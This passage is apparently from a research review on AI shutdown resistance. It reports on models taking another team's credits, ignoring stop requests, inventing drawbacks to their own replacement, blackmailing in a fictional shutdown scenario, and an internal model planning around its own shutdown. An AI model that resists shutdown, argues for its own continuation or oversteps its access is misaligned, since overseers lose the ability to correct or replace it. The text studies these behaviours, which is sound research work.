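Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, and existential language made almost none. Their behavior depended on whether the shortcut would get the job done. In most cases the researchers could trace to the task, the model had tried the official procedure first. When one budget was too small and the official ways to fix it failed, GLM-5.1 took credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

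We would expect this pattern if models break rules in order to finish their work. But the models still followed the rules in more than 80% of runs where doing so left no official way to finish the task. Most models apparently give the rules more weight than the task, at least when the task is small. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that behavior alone doesn't reveal a motive, and the overall rate is weak evidence about shutdown in particular because it combines several kinds of shortcut.

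### Stop requests during recorded work

Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests, which covered only shutdown, and found that models usually stopped when they could check who was asking. Differences between kinds of request help explain why the models sometimes didn't stop.

One of the six requests said that the team had canceled the task and wouldn't use the model's changes. This should remove the reason to stay on for a model that does so only to finish its work, much as a replacement machine removes the paperclip agent's reason. The cancellation request produced the least non-compliance in all three collections of tasks. In recorded conversations with developers, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. This supports the view that staying on is a means of finishing the work, but the wording of a request also has an effect. When the researchers removed the signature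 check, an order from a manager produced the lowest rate instead.

The timing of shutdown requests suggests that non-compliance has two separate causes. On one set of programming tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, and models more often said that they had nearly finished. On command-line tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it stopped calling the requests suspicious. A model that doubts a request is genuine may be willing to shut down for its real operator, so counting every refusal as resistance overstates the incentive.

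On the programming tasks, 52% of the non-compliant responses gave no reason for not complying. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations. The judges gave the benchmark sessions an average probability of at least 0.95. The developer conversations scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use, and compliance there was also high. That makes it less likely that the models behave well in these tests only because they recognize them as tests. But the tests cover only goals that a user gives the model, not goals it might have acquired in training.

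### Looking for a preference about shutdown itself

To test whether a model cares about staying in operation for reasons other than finishing its work, researchers have to give it no work to finish. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* by asking 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was in that role, and switching when it was in the role of the new one.

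Most of the models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, with GPT-5.2 at 61.3%. When playing the old system, models often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when playing the other role.

This is closer to a preference about shutdown, but it could also be advocacy. A lawyer who argues for whichever side hires her would show the same reversal without caring who wins. The effect was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, and it weakened as the gap grew. If the models do prefer to stay on, most would give up only a little performance to do so. The bias fell when models reasoned for longer before answering, from 76.6% to 33.2% between two versions of Qwen3-30B. This suggests that much of the bias is careless rather than strategic.

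Training can create a stronger attachment. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, a user repeatedly asked a university help-desk assistant for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university leave it running through a change of systems. It didn't refuse or deceive anyone. This shows that a model can learn to argue for its own continuation when its user wants something else, but not that ordinary training produces such a model.

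Models may also resist shutdowns other than their own. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither motive comes from trying to finish a task, and a model that is neutral about its own shutdown could still have both.

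More dramatic experiments are hard to interpret for a different reason. In a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, models in a fictional company learned that someone planned to shut them down, and some resorted to blackmail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts this as weak evidence of self-preservation. In the scenario, a model could protect its goal only through harmful action, so it may have been solving the problem it was given. The review also notes that such experiments test reactions to an immediate threat rather than quieter preparation over a long period.

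In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case in which the shutdown threat wasn't staged. An internal model working as a research assistant had read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), the model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It saved notes for a handover, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked them for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system. The OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams said that this didn't amount to misalignment, but that preparing for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

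A preference for continuing the research explains the model's behavior at least as well as a preference for survival, and the model kept the people involved informed. But it started planning around the shutdown before anyone asked it to stop, a stage that Thornley's theorem describes and most of the tests leave out. A test of that stage would let a model change how likely it was to be asked to stop, but only by doing its task somewhat worse. It would compare cases where another system could finish the task with cases where none could. A model protecting its work would accept the loss only when no other system could finish, so accepting it in both cases would show a preference for staying in operation.
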